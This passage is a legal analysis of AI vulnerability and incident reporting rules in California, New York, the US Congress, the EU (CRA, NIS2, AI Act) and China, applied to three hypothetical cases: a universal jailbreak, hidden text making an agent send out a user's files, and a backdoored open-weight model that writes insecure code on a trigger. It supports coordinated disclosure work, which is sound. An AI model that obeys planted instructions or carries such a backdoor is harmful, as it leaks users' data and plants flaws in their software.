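When a researcher emails a developer a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, the California deadline does not start, even if the jailbreak works every time. It would start if the developer discovered that someone had used the answers in an attack that injured 60 people. The deception category comes closest to a duty to report a flaw, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. But the model must have deceived its developer, and a finder's warning that it might do so is not enough.

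New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing threshold and mainly targets developers with revenue above $500 million. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. Illinois also has a frontier AI law with incident duties, which adds another threshold and deadline to check. A company subject to more than one of these laws would be wise to prepare for the shortest deadline.

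California's Act also requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. This could help a finder who has evidence of real harm and can't get the developer to respond. It is not meant for reporting ordinary jailbreaks.

### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July. Sen. Warner's office (2026) presents it partly as a way to modernise how the government identifies and discloses AI vulnerabilities. Within a year, NIST and CISA would have to create a voluntary, confidential system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics to report AI incidents. NIST would publish suitable cases in a database, without naming those affected unless they agreed, and would have to consult the developer before publishing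 a safety incident.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. A safety incident is any event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so an event can qualify without harming anyone. The public release of a powerful jailbreak might qualify, and perhaps even its discovery. NIST would have 180 days to publish non-binding examples of what "materially increases" means, and the definition's reach would depend heavily on them.

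The bill's definition of a vulnerability could also bring jailbreaks closer to the official registries. Its list of techniques includes attacks that "circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system, which seems to describe jailbreaks. But the definition also requires a weakness that someone could exploit to subvert confidentiality, integrity or availability, and there is an old dispute over whether forbidden output breaches any of these. The bill would tell NIST and CISA to make the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE programme cover AI vulnerabilities as far as practicable, and to identify those that need a different process, so not every jailbreak would automatically get a CVE number.

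Another part of the bill concerns flaws the government knows about. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret, for example to use it in intelligence work. The bill would give them 90 days to assess whether that process can handle AI vulnerabilities. If it could not, and the agencies thought such flaws deserved review, they would have to set up a process that could.

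The bill's strictest duty, which has little to do with finders, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to an advanced model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. After a seven-day period to comply, the fine would be at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that developers could release the model without the government's approval and without fixing what the agency found. The law firm contrasts this with an existing executive order, under which companies can choose to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release.

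The bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* records its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* listed no cosponsors or further action as of August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though Warner could reintroduce it.

A House bill from Congressman Moran goes further in one respect, because the incidents it covers include model "capabilities that could enable offensive cyberattacks against critical infrastructure", according to a press release on Capitol Releases. A developer might therefore have to report such a capability before anyone had misused it, which would be much closer to a duty to report flaws.

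### Using a coordinator in the three cases

Case 1 suits CERT/CC because the jailbreak affects three competing developers and closely resembles the one in VU#667211. The researcher should name all three developers in the first report, so that none gets only 17 days' warning as X did. The report should also include the success rate on each chatbot. If the forbidden answers are only mildly harmful, CERT/CC may decline, and the researcher could instead use FLARE-AI or email each developer separately. No federal or state deadline applies to the jailbreak itself.

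In Case 2, where hidden text makes an agent send out its user's files, CERT/CC can contact the seller or the model's developer if either doesn't respond for two weeks, and it may know of other companies that built agents on the same model. The dummy files provide the strong evidence that CERT/CC looks for, but it might still decline the case if the agent has few users. Evidence that criminals had used the attack would be a reason to publish before the 45 days end, and could also trigger duties to notify people whose data was stolen. California's frontier law would probably not apply, because stolen files alone are unlikely to meet its thresholds for injury or damage.

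Case 3, the backdoored open-weight model, needs more care because the developer may have planted the backdoor. CERT/CC normally forwards a report to the developer as soon as it can, which could give a dishonest developer time to remove evidence. The small company should explain this suspicion in the form's private comments box and ask CERT/CC to discuss whom to notify, and in what order, before it contacts anyone. The company should also identify the website that hosts the model and the people who have published modified versions, since they can warn users or withdraw their copies.

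A 45-day embargo is also harder to justify in Case 3, since people would keep using the model to write insecure code in the meantime. The company could ask CERT/CC to publish a notice much earlier that identifies the affected files by their digital fingerprints and omits the trigger phrase. If CERT/CC refuses, the company is free to publish that warning itself.

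## Meeting the European Union's reporting deadlines

A company that sells AI in the European Union may have as little as 24 hours to report a problem to the authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires reports of flaws that attackers have used and of attacks on the maker itself, while the AI Act requires reports of serious harm. Both laws put the duty on companies, including American and Chinese ones that sell in the EU. Neither law requires someone who merely finds a flaw to report it, although Belgium gives finders legal protection only if they report to its national centre.

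### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU. The European Commission published guidance on the law on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the law firm Lewis Silkin expects national authorities to follow the guidance.

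Under the guidance, software that people run on their own devices is a product, while software they only reach over the internet usually is not. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary, contrasts an app installed on a phone with a web application opened in a browser. Browser extensions also count as products. AI companies often offer the same chatbot as both an installed app and a web application.

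An installed app can also bring the developer's servers under the CRA. The law covers "remote data processing" if the app could not perform one of its functions without it and the app's maker designed the processing software or had it made to order. A chatbot app cannot answer questions without its model, so the software that runs the model probably falls under the CRA when one company makes both. A company with a phone app may therefore have to report an attack that a competitor with only a website would not have to report. No court has yet applied this test to a chatbot.

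Companies whose services run only in a browser still have some reporting duties. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of important organisations, covers medium-sized and large companies that run cloud services. These companies must report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, but NIS2 does not require them to report a flaw that has caused no incident.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. The CRA generally exempts free and open-source software that its developer does not make money from. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software qualifies as open-source only if its source code is public and its licence lets everyone use, change and share it. Many open-weight licences forbid some uses, so models released under them may not qualify. A developer that uses a free model to sell other services may also lose the exemption.

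It is unclear whether a file of model weights is software. The CRA defines software as computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions in machine code or a programming language, whereas weights are numbers that software processes. A developer could argue that weights alone are not a product, though this would be less convincing if the developer also supplied the code to run them.

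### Which company has to report

The report must come from the manufacturer, which is the company that markets the product under its own name, whether it developed the product or paid someone else to. In Case 2, where hidden text makes an agent send out its user's files, the manufacturer is the company that sells the agent, even though another company made the model.

The European Commission's draft says that a manufacturer should treat another company's ready-made online service much like a component. The manufacturer must assess the service's risks and reduce them in its own product. The same applies to services that the supplier has only slightly modified, so a lightly customised model would probably still be a component. The model's developer is not the agent's manufacturer, but it may have its own duty to report if attackers use the same flaw against its app.

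According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. If ten companies sell agents built on one model, and criminals exploit a flaw in the model to attack one company's customers, that company must report the flaw and the other nine may do so voluntarily. NCSC Ireland, the Irish cybersecurity authority, uses broader wording in its instructions, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which tell manufacturers to report an exploited flaw in a component once they confirm that their product is "affected". Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so they would be wise to ask which reading the authority uses.

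From 11 December 2027, when most of the CRA takes effect, manufacturers must also report vulnerabilities in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. The draft limits this duty to flaws in the component itself and excludes those that arise from how the manufacturer combined it with other code. For prompt injection, the duty therefore depends on the dispute over whether the model or the application is at fault. If it is the application, as NVIDIA says, the seller in Case 2 has no duty to tell the model's developer. The draft still encourages manufacturers to share what they learn when integration reveals unexpected behaviour, and the seller should do so here because other agents may have the same problem.

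Foundations and other organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that they must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

### What starts the clock

Under the CRA, a manufacturer must report an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one for which there is "reliable evidence" that someone with malicious intent has used it on a system without the owner's permission. ENISA describes these as vulnerabilities that attackers are "currently" exploiting, but the legal definition is in the past tense, so even a single attack that has ended may still have to be reported.

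According to the law's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, good-faith discoveries do not trigger the reporting deadlines. The finder's demonstration in Case 2 therefore doesn't trigger them, because it used dummy files and the finder's own accounts. But after receiving the finder's report, the seller should search its records for real victims. If it finds that customers' agents read similar hidden text and then sent files to an unknown address, it probably has reliable evidence of exploitation.

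The deadline runs from when the manufacturer "becomes aware" of the exploitation. Orrick says the guidance gives this phrase the same meaning as under NIS2 and the EU's data protection law. Under those rules, a company is aware once a prompt initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that an incident has occurred. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. Even a vague complaint is risky to ignore, although it may only oblige the company to investigate.

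A seller may find it difficult to reach reasonable certainty that an agent has been attacked. Agents routinely send files for legitimate reasons, and prompt injection may leave no malicious software behind. The only evidence may be a sentence on a web page that the attacker has since deleted. A seller that does not record what its agents read may never learn of an attack, although keeping those records creates privacy risks.

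Manufacturers must report exploitation of old products, even ones they no longer support, unless they knew about it before 11 September 2026.

The CRA also requires manufacturers to report "severe incidents". These include attacks on a manufacturer's development or maintenance processes that could put users at risk, such as inserting malicious code into a software update channel. Poisoning a developer's training data or replacing its model file could count as a severe incident even if no one had yet used the resulting backdoor.

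### The reporting deadlines and penalties

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

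The early warning can be very short. The fuller notification describes the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack, and anything the company or its users can do about them. The final report covers severity, impact and the fix, along with any information about the attacker.

If the seller in Case 2 becomes aware of an attack at 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, its early warning is due by 4 p.m. on Saturday and its fuller notification by 4 p.m. on Monday. If it releases a safeguard on 12 March, the final report is due by 26 March.

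Because of the words "or mitigating", a partial safeguard is enough to start the 14 days. For example, the seller might make the agent ask the user before any file leaves the computer, even though hidden text could still trick the model. The company then couldn't wait for a complete fix for prompt injection before filing its final report.

Companies file all of these reports through a single online platform run by ENISA. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it was live by mid-September. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available. If the company has no EU establishment, the team depends on where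 its representative, importer, distributor or users are, in that order. NCSC Ireland accepts emailed reports only if ENISA has declared the platform offline, and the company must still file the official report afterwards.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users. Under the European Commission's draft, the manufacturer need not publish the details, and can limit them to the customers concerned if publication would help attackers. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team can inform users itself.

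Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies do not face these fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards do not face them at all. The article on penalties does not take effect until 11 December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duties began, so it is unclear what fine, if any, a company risks for a late report before then.

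### Whether a jailbreak counts as active exploitation

Suppose a fraudster with an ordinary account uses the jailbreak in Case 1 to get help with a scam. An authority could reasonably argue that the developer must report this. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and under EU law such threats include those that harm "other persons" as well as computers. The fraudster is malicious and acts without the system owner's permission, because the developer owns the system and allows people to use the chatbot but not to bypass its safeguards.

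The developer could reply that the fraudster only sent text to the chatbot, which was allowed. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of misused access in *Van Buren*, though about a different law. The CRA's recitals also describe active exploitation as a "security breach" that affects users or other people. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer has not exposed anyone's data or lost control of a machine. If every malicious jailbreak counted, the largest developers might have to file reports constantly, and the national teams could do little with them.

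The developer has the better argument about most jailbreaks. Its position is weaker if a criminal uses the jailbreak to write malicious software and then breaks into a hospital's systems with it. The break-in is a security breach, and a flaw in the chatbot partly caused it. But the criminal exploited the jailbreak in the developer's system, not the hospital's, and it isn't clear that the definition covers this. No EU court has ruled on the question. A developer that learns of such an attack can avoid the problem by reporting the attack voluntarily.

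The answer is simpler when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They own the system, so they have the owner's permission to jailbreak their copy.

Prompt injection fits the definition much better because the attacker is an outsider. In Case 2, it makes no difference whether the "system" is the user's laptop or the seller's server, since neither owner allowed the attacker to take the files. The loss of confidential data is also an ordinary kind of security breach.

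In Case 3, the small company that discovers the backdoor has no duty under the CRA if it only uses the model internally. If it sells a coding tool built on the model, it is a manufacturer and must report once it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited the backdoor in its tool. Such evidence could be hard to get, because an attacker might hide the trigger phrase in a customer's project, wait for the tool to write insecure code, and break into the finished program months later. The customer would see a flaw in its own program and might never suspect the tool.

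| Situation | Duty to report under the CRA | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher demonstrates Case 2 with dummy files | No | The recitals address this directly |
| A criminal uses Case 2 against an installed agent | Yes, for the seller | Follows closely from the definition |
| A criminal uses Case 2 against an agent that runs only in a browser | Probably not | Rests on non-binding guidance |
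| A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account | Probably not | Interpretation |
| Someone jailbreaks their own copy of an open-weight model | No | Follows closely from the definition |
| A criminal uses the backdoor in Case 3 against a commercial coding tool | Probably, for the tool's seller | Interpretation |

### National coordinators and the European database

A finder in the EU can get help from a public coordinator. NIS2 requires each member state to give one of its incident response teams this role, which resembles CERT/CC's. Finders can ask to remain anonymous. If a flaw could significantly affect more than one country, their coordinators are supposed to work together. NIS2 sets no standard period before publication, so finders should ask the coordinator what period it uses.

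A coordinator may accept voluntary reports. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the CRA lets anyone report a vulnerability, a threat or a near miss involving a product. ENISA has indicated that its platform will accept such reports sometime after the September launch. Until then, finders should contact the national coordinator directly.

Finders should also be able to reach companies more easily from December 2027, when manufacturers will need a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and a contact point that is not purely automated, so a support chatbot will not be enough. Many of the AI companies in the Edinburgh study had no reporting channel, and any that sell products covered by the CRA will have to create one.

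ENISA opened a public European vulnerability database in May 2025, as NIS2 requires. It is separate from the confidential reporting platform. Under the CRA's recitals, ENISA should add an exploited vulnerability to the database only after the manufacturer has fixed it and with the manufacturer's agreement.

From December 2027, manufacturers must not put products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" on the market. According to the European Commission's draft, a vulnerability is known if it appears in the European database or the CVE list. A researcher's private report may also make it known. The finder's email in Case 2 could therefore affect whether the seller may release its next agent, even if no criminal has ever used the flaw.

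This rule could ban almost every agent if read literally, since nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. The draft avoids this by making the duty depend on risk. The manufacturer has to consider how serious and exploitable the vulnerability is, and decide whether it can sell the product securely. A seller might reasonably argue that its agent is safe enough because it can't send files without the user's approval. A seller would have a harder time defending an agent with unrestricted access to the user's email and bank account.

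### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to models whether people download them or use them in a browser. Its reporting duties depend on harm, so a company can have to report an accident in which there was no attacker and no vulnerability. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
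- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026.

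The Act sets no fixed reporting deadline for these developers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for developers that choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's general duty still applies to companies that have not signed.

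The Act does set deadlines for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

| What happened | General-purpose models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
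| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

Under the Code, the reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

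A jailbreak demonstrated in a laboratory is not a serious incident. If a criminal used the jailbreak in Case 1 to plan an attack that killed one person, developers that had signed the Code would have 10 days to report it. The same misuse would generally have to cause far more harm to trigger California's law. The Code's deadline for stolen model weights is also easier to trigger than California's, because it applies even if nobody is hurt.

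The theft of files in Case 2 could also fall under the AI Act if the files contained personal data and the agent ran on a model with systemic risk. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so a serious breach of that law might count as a serious incident, though it is less clear that the leak of one person's holiday plans would.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The rules on which systems are high-risk start on the same dates, so the reporting duty seems to have little practical effect before then.

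Once the rules apply, the maker of a tool that screens job applicants might have to report that the tool had been unlawfully rejecting women. The maker would report to the authority in the country where this happened, not to the AI Office. If hidden text in CVs had caused the problem and the tool was an installed product, the maker might also need to report under the CRA. Orrick says the Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws apply together.

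### The danger of reporting unfixed flaws

In an open letter in October 2023, before the CRA became law, more than 50 security experts opposed its 24-hour deadline. They warned that it would give dozens of government bodies a continuously updated list of unfixed vulnerabilities. Spies and criminals would have a reason to break into that list, and governments could use it for their own surveillance or hacking. The experts also feared that officials would interfere while researchers and companies were still working on a fix.

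The letter asked lawmakers to drop the requirement or change it. Under the proposed changes, companies would have 72 hours to report after an effective remedy became available, and agencies would have to promise not to use the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. The experts also wanted to exempt vulnerabilities found through good-faith research. The final law includes that exemption but keeps the 24-hour deadline and does not explicitly ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence.

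Supporters of the deadline can point out that the CRA's duty begins only after an attacker has used the vulnerability, whereas China's also applies to unused ones. They can argue that since at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, other possible victims need protection. This argument is good when attacks are widespread, but weaker when one careful group has used a flaw against a few targets, because a leaked report could reveal the flaw to many more attackers.

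The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, ENISA and the 27 national teams each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25 per cent. The real figure could be much lower or higher, and not every report goes to every country.

The law requires the platform to keep reports confidential and lets the company say how sensitive it considers the information. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that first receives a report can delay sending it to the others for as long as strictly necessary. This might be justified if a coordinated disclosure is under way, or if a fix is expected soon and immediate circulation would do more harm than good. A separate regulation the Commission adopted in December 2025 sets out the conditions in more detail.

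In "particularly exceptional" cases, such as when wider circulation would create an imminent and serious security risk, even ENISA may at first learn only which product was involved and the general nature of the attack. It would get the rest once the danger had passed. If ENISA believes the whole EU market is at risk, it can recommend that the national team release the full report.

These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but a government body decides whether to grant a delay. The company can only request one, and it must still send its own report within 24 hours. The safeguards also don't fully address the worry about surveillance, because the first national team always receives the report. The brevity of the early warning probably offers more protection, since a notice that an attack exists is far less useful to a thief than working attack code.

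A general description of a flaw may help attackers more when the flaw is in an AI system. With a router, an attacker who has only a general description usually still has a lot of technical work to do. But "Hidden text in a calendar invitation makes the agent forward emails" is almost a complete set of instructions, because anyone could try different wordings until one worked. If the maker has only a partial remedy, the description could stay useful to attackers for a long time. Companies should therefore leave the exact wording of a prompt out of their early reports unless the authorities need it to protect users.

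It is too early to judge who was right. By early December 2026, less than three months after the platform opened, neither ENISA nor the Commission appeared to have published figures on how many reports had arrived, how many involved AI or how often national teams had delayed circulation. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due in September 2028. No leak is publicly known, which is mildly reassuring, but a spy agency that had gained access to the platform would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

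## Meeting China's two-day reporting rule

China's 2021 Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) require a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates supervision, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues people who exploit vulnerabilities.

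The RMSV does not mention AI. It applies to companies and people in China, including researchers there who study foreign products. An American developer that does no business in China has no duties under it.

### What each person must do

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, groups the duties by who must carry them out. "Providers", the companies that supply hardware or software, have the most demanding duties. They must keep a working channel for vulnerability reports and store records of them for at least six months. A provider that discovers or hears of a vulnerability must verify it immediately, assess the danger and arrange a fix.

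The provider must also report to MIIT's National Vulnerability Database within two days. According to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, the report has to give the product's name, model and version, along with the vulnerability's technical characteristics, possible harm and reach. This is more than the European Union asks for in its 24-hour early warning. MIIT's database passes the information to a national centre for security notices and to the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT. (Intelligence agencies may also get access.)

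If the flaw is in a component from another company, the provider must tell that company immediately. The provider must also warn users who need to install an update, explain the fix and give them technical help.

Network operators, which own or run networks and online services, have fewer duties. They must accept reports, keep the same records, and promptly verify and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. The RMSV sets no two-day reporting deadline for them.

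For researchers and others who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities, most of the rules are restrictions:

- They may not publish a vulnerability before the provider has made a fix available.
- They may not publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that a network operator is currently using.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger cybersecurity.
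- They may not deliberately exaggerate the danger.
- They may not give an undisclosed vulnerability to anyone abroad except the product's provider.
- When they do publish, they must include a fix or a way to reduce the risk.
- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's permission to publish.

A researcher who thinks the public needs a warning before a product is fixed must first assess the matter with the product's provider, then report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The ministries arrange an assessment and publish the vulnerability themselves. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, but the RMSV sets no date after which a Chinese researcher can publish alone. If a provider never produces a fix, the researcher may have to wait indefinitely.

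The exception for a product's provider lets Chinese researchers report flaws directly to foreign companies. The Chinese AI company Z.ai keeps a public ledger of flaws in other organisations' software, including Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system. Z.ai Security's *披露账本* ("Disclosure Ledger") lists 2,436 flaws, and Z.ai has made 53 of them public. Several of the public entries have both a CVE number and one from the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), a separate government registry.

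### Who has to report to the government

The RMSV requires only providers to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days, though people often think this duty applies to everyone in China who finds one. It "encourages" other people and organisations to tell the provider, as HackerOne notes in its summary of Article 6, and to send the information to MIIT or other official databases. A student who finds a flaw in a chatbot can therefore keep quiet about it without breaking the RMSV.

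Even specialist guides get the details wrong. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, assigns the two-day duty to network operators. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* correctly assigns it to vendors, but describes Article 4 as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" vulnerability information. According to Duan and Xie, the ban covers only people who do so unlawfully. Without that limit, the RMSV would outlaw the bug bounties it encourages companies to offer.

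The best-known case under the RMSV involved a company that did not provide the flawed product. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. Alibaba Cloud reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. This was normal coordinated disclosure, and the RMSV allows people to tell a foreign provider about its own product. MIIT said it learned of the flaw from other security organisations on 9 December, about two weeks after Alibaba Cloud's report.

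That month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing threat and vulnerability information. The stated reason was that the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the authorities. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first recognised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

Alibaba Cloud presumably used Log4j in its own products, so the RMSV may have required it, as a provider, to report the flaw within two days. But MIIT did not announce a fine or a finding that the company had broken the RMSV. MIIT may instead have expected more from an official partner than the law requires of everyone. The suspension fits this explanation better, since it temporarily withdrew a privilege and imposed no legal penalty.

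Either way, large Chinese technology companies have good reason to tell MIIT about serious flaws in other people's products. The case is much weaker evidence about the incentives of a university researcher with no government partnership to lose.

### The penalties

A provider that breaks the RMSV first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. It faces a fine if it refuses, or if its failure endangers cybersecurity. The fine amounts Duan and Xie give date from 2021, and an amended Cybersecurity Law raised several of them on 1 January 2026.

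| Who | Fine in 2021, in yuan | Fine since January 2026, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 50,000 to 500,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Ordinary network operator | 10,000 to 100,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 100,000 to 1 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Researcher or organisation that publishes unlawfully | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |

(The 2021 minimum for critical infrastructure comes from the Chinese version of the lawyers' article, 段 and 解 (2021), *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*, because the English one seems to have lost a zero.)

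Half a million yuan is about $70,000, which is trivial for a large AI company. Since January, though, fines can reach 2 million yuan if a company's failure causes, for example, a very large data leak, and 10 million if critical infrastructure loses its main functions. Managers can also be fined personally.

Besides imposing fines, the authorities can close an offending website or revoke a business licence. Someone who exploits vulnerabilities to endanger cybersecurity, or unlawfully collects, sells or publishes them, can be detained for up to 15 days even if the act is not a crime. Such a penalty also bars the person from key cybersecurity jobs for five years, and a criminal conviction bars them for life. A young security researcher would probably fear the job ban more than the fine.

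Public examples of enforcement are easier to find for slow repairs than for late reports. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) describes a penalty that the Cyberspace Administration's Qingdao office imposed on a technology company for violations that included failing to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

### New databases for AI flaws

MIIT's database for security vulnerabilities in AI products (CAIVD) opened on 12 December 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, built it. According to the financial news service 智通財經 (2025), CAIVD is part of a system of one main database and five specialist ones, which also covers industrial equipment, mobile apps and connected vehicles. The academy will collect and verify vulnerabilities in AI products and press providers to fix them.

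The launch announcement did not define an "AI product" or list the types of flaw CAIVD accepts. It would be reasonable to send CAIVD a report about a prompt injection that steals files, or about malicious code in a model file. A finder with a jailbreak should first ask whether CAIVD accepts it. CAIVD did not change who has to report, because the RMSV places that duty on providers and a new database cannot extend it.

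MIIT seems to intend to use CAIVD for more than storing records. At a press conference on 26 August 2026, vice-minister Xin Guobin promised to develop the database and put it to good use, and to monitor AI risks and share information about them (卢 and 代, 2026, *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库*). He did not say how many flaws the database had received.

A second national database for AI vulnerabilities, AIVD, has been running since April 2026. It was set up by CNNVD, which belongs to a testing centre that foreign researchers link to the Ministry of State Security. In September, AIVD named its first group of supporting companies. One of them, the security company Venustech, says in a statement published by 新浪网, *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026), that its work includes submitting and verifying vulnerabilities and responding to urgent risks. Reporting to AIVD probably doesn't satisfy the two-day rule, since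 the RMSV names MIIT's platform as the place for providers' reports. After the Alibaba case, AIVD's partners may also feel obliged to report.

Finders can also use private vulnerability collection platforms, which must register with MIIT. On 10 November 2026, 18 of these platforms signed a code of conduct with MIIT's database, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The code's 18 articles cover how the platforms manage users and collect, assess and publish vulnerabilities. A researcher who uses one of these platforms should check whether it also forwards reports to the government.

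### The OpenClaw alerts

Chinese authorities have paid particular attention to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and run commands on its user's computer. In February 2026, MIIT's platform warned that attackers could break into installations with default or careless settings. In March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent reveal a user's secret keys. That attack is almost the same as the one in Case 2.

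On 2 April CNNVD reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). The security company 360 later examined OpenClaw and ten products derived from it and reported 23 separate vulnerabilities, 12 of them rated high severity or above, according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026). 360 found 13 more in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Flowise's developers confirmed 12 of these and had fixed five. The flaws across the two studies included prompt injection.

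These figures come from 360's own publicity. 360 says regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 vulnerabilities it credits to its AI tool across all products. Still, it makes the useful point that agent products built on one framework can inherit its flaws. The RMSV addresses this by requiring a provider to warn its component makers and its customers, including companies that build on its product. If every provider complied, a warning about OpenClaw would eventually reach the makers of all ten derived products.

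The alerts advised users but created no new duties. China also plans a mandatory standard for agents, which could turn some of that advice into requirements for companies that sell agents.

### Whether a hosted model is a network product

The RMSV applies to "network products", which it describes only as including hardware and software. An agent installed on a laptop almost certainly qualifies. A chatbot used in a browser is harder to classify, because the developer provides a service rather than software to install.

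The Cybersecurity Law mentions network products and network services separately, which suggests that a service is not a product. On this reading, the company behind a browser-only chatbot is a network operator that must fix the flaw promptly but is not subject to the RMSV's two-day deadline.

MIIT could answer that leaving out popular chatbots because of how people reach them would partly defeat the purpose of CAIVD. Many of those chatbots also come as mobile apps, which already have a specialist database. If the app and the website depend on the same model, it would be odd to require the developer to report a flaw in one but not the other.

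The distinction seems a correct reading of the text, but I would not want a developer to rely on it. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of both products and services to fix vulnerabilities immediately, tell users and report to the authorities in line with the relevant rules, though it sets no number of days. The developer of a browser-only chatbot may therefore have to report a vulnerability even if the RMSV's deadline doesn't apply, and reporting within two days is the safer course.

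The amended law also has a new article on AI. It promises support for AI research and stronger monitoring of risks, but does not define an AI vulnerability or require anyone to report one.

The RMSV has no general exemption for free or open-source software, unlike the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. A Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model may therefore be a provider even if it earns nothing from the model. The developer could argue, as developers might in Europe, that weights alone are not software.

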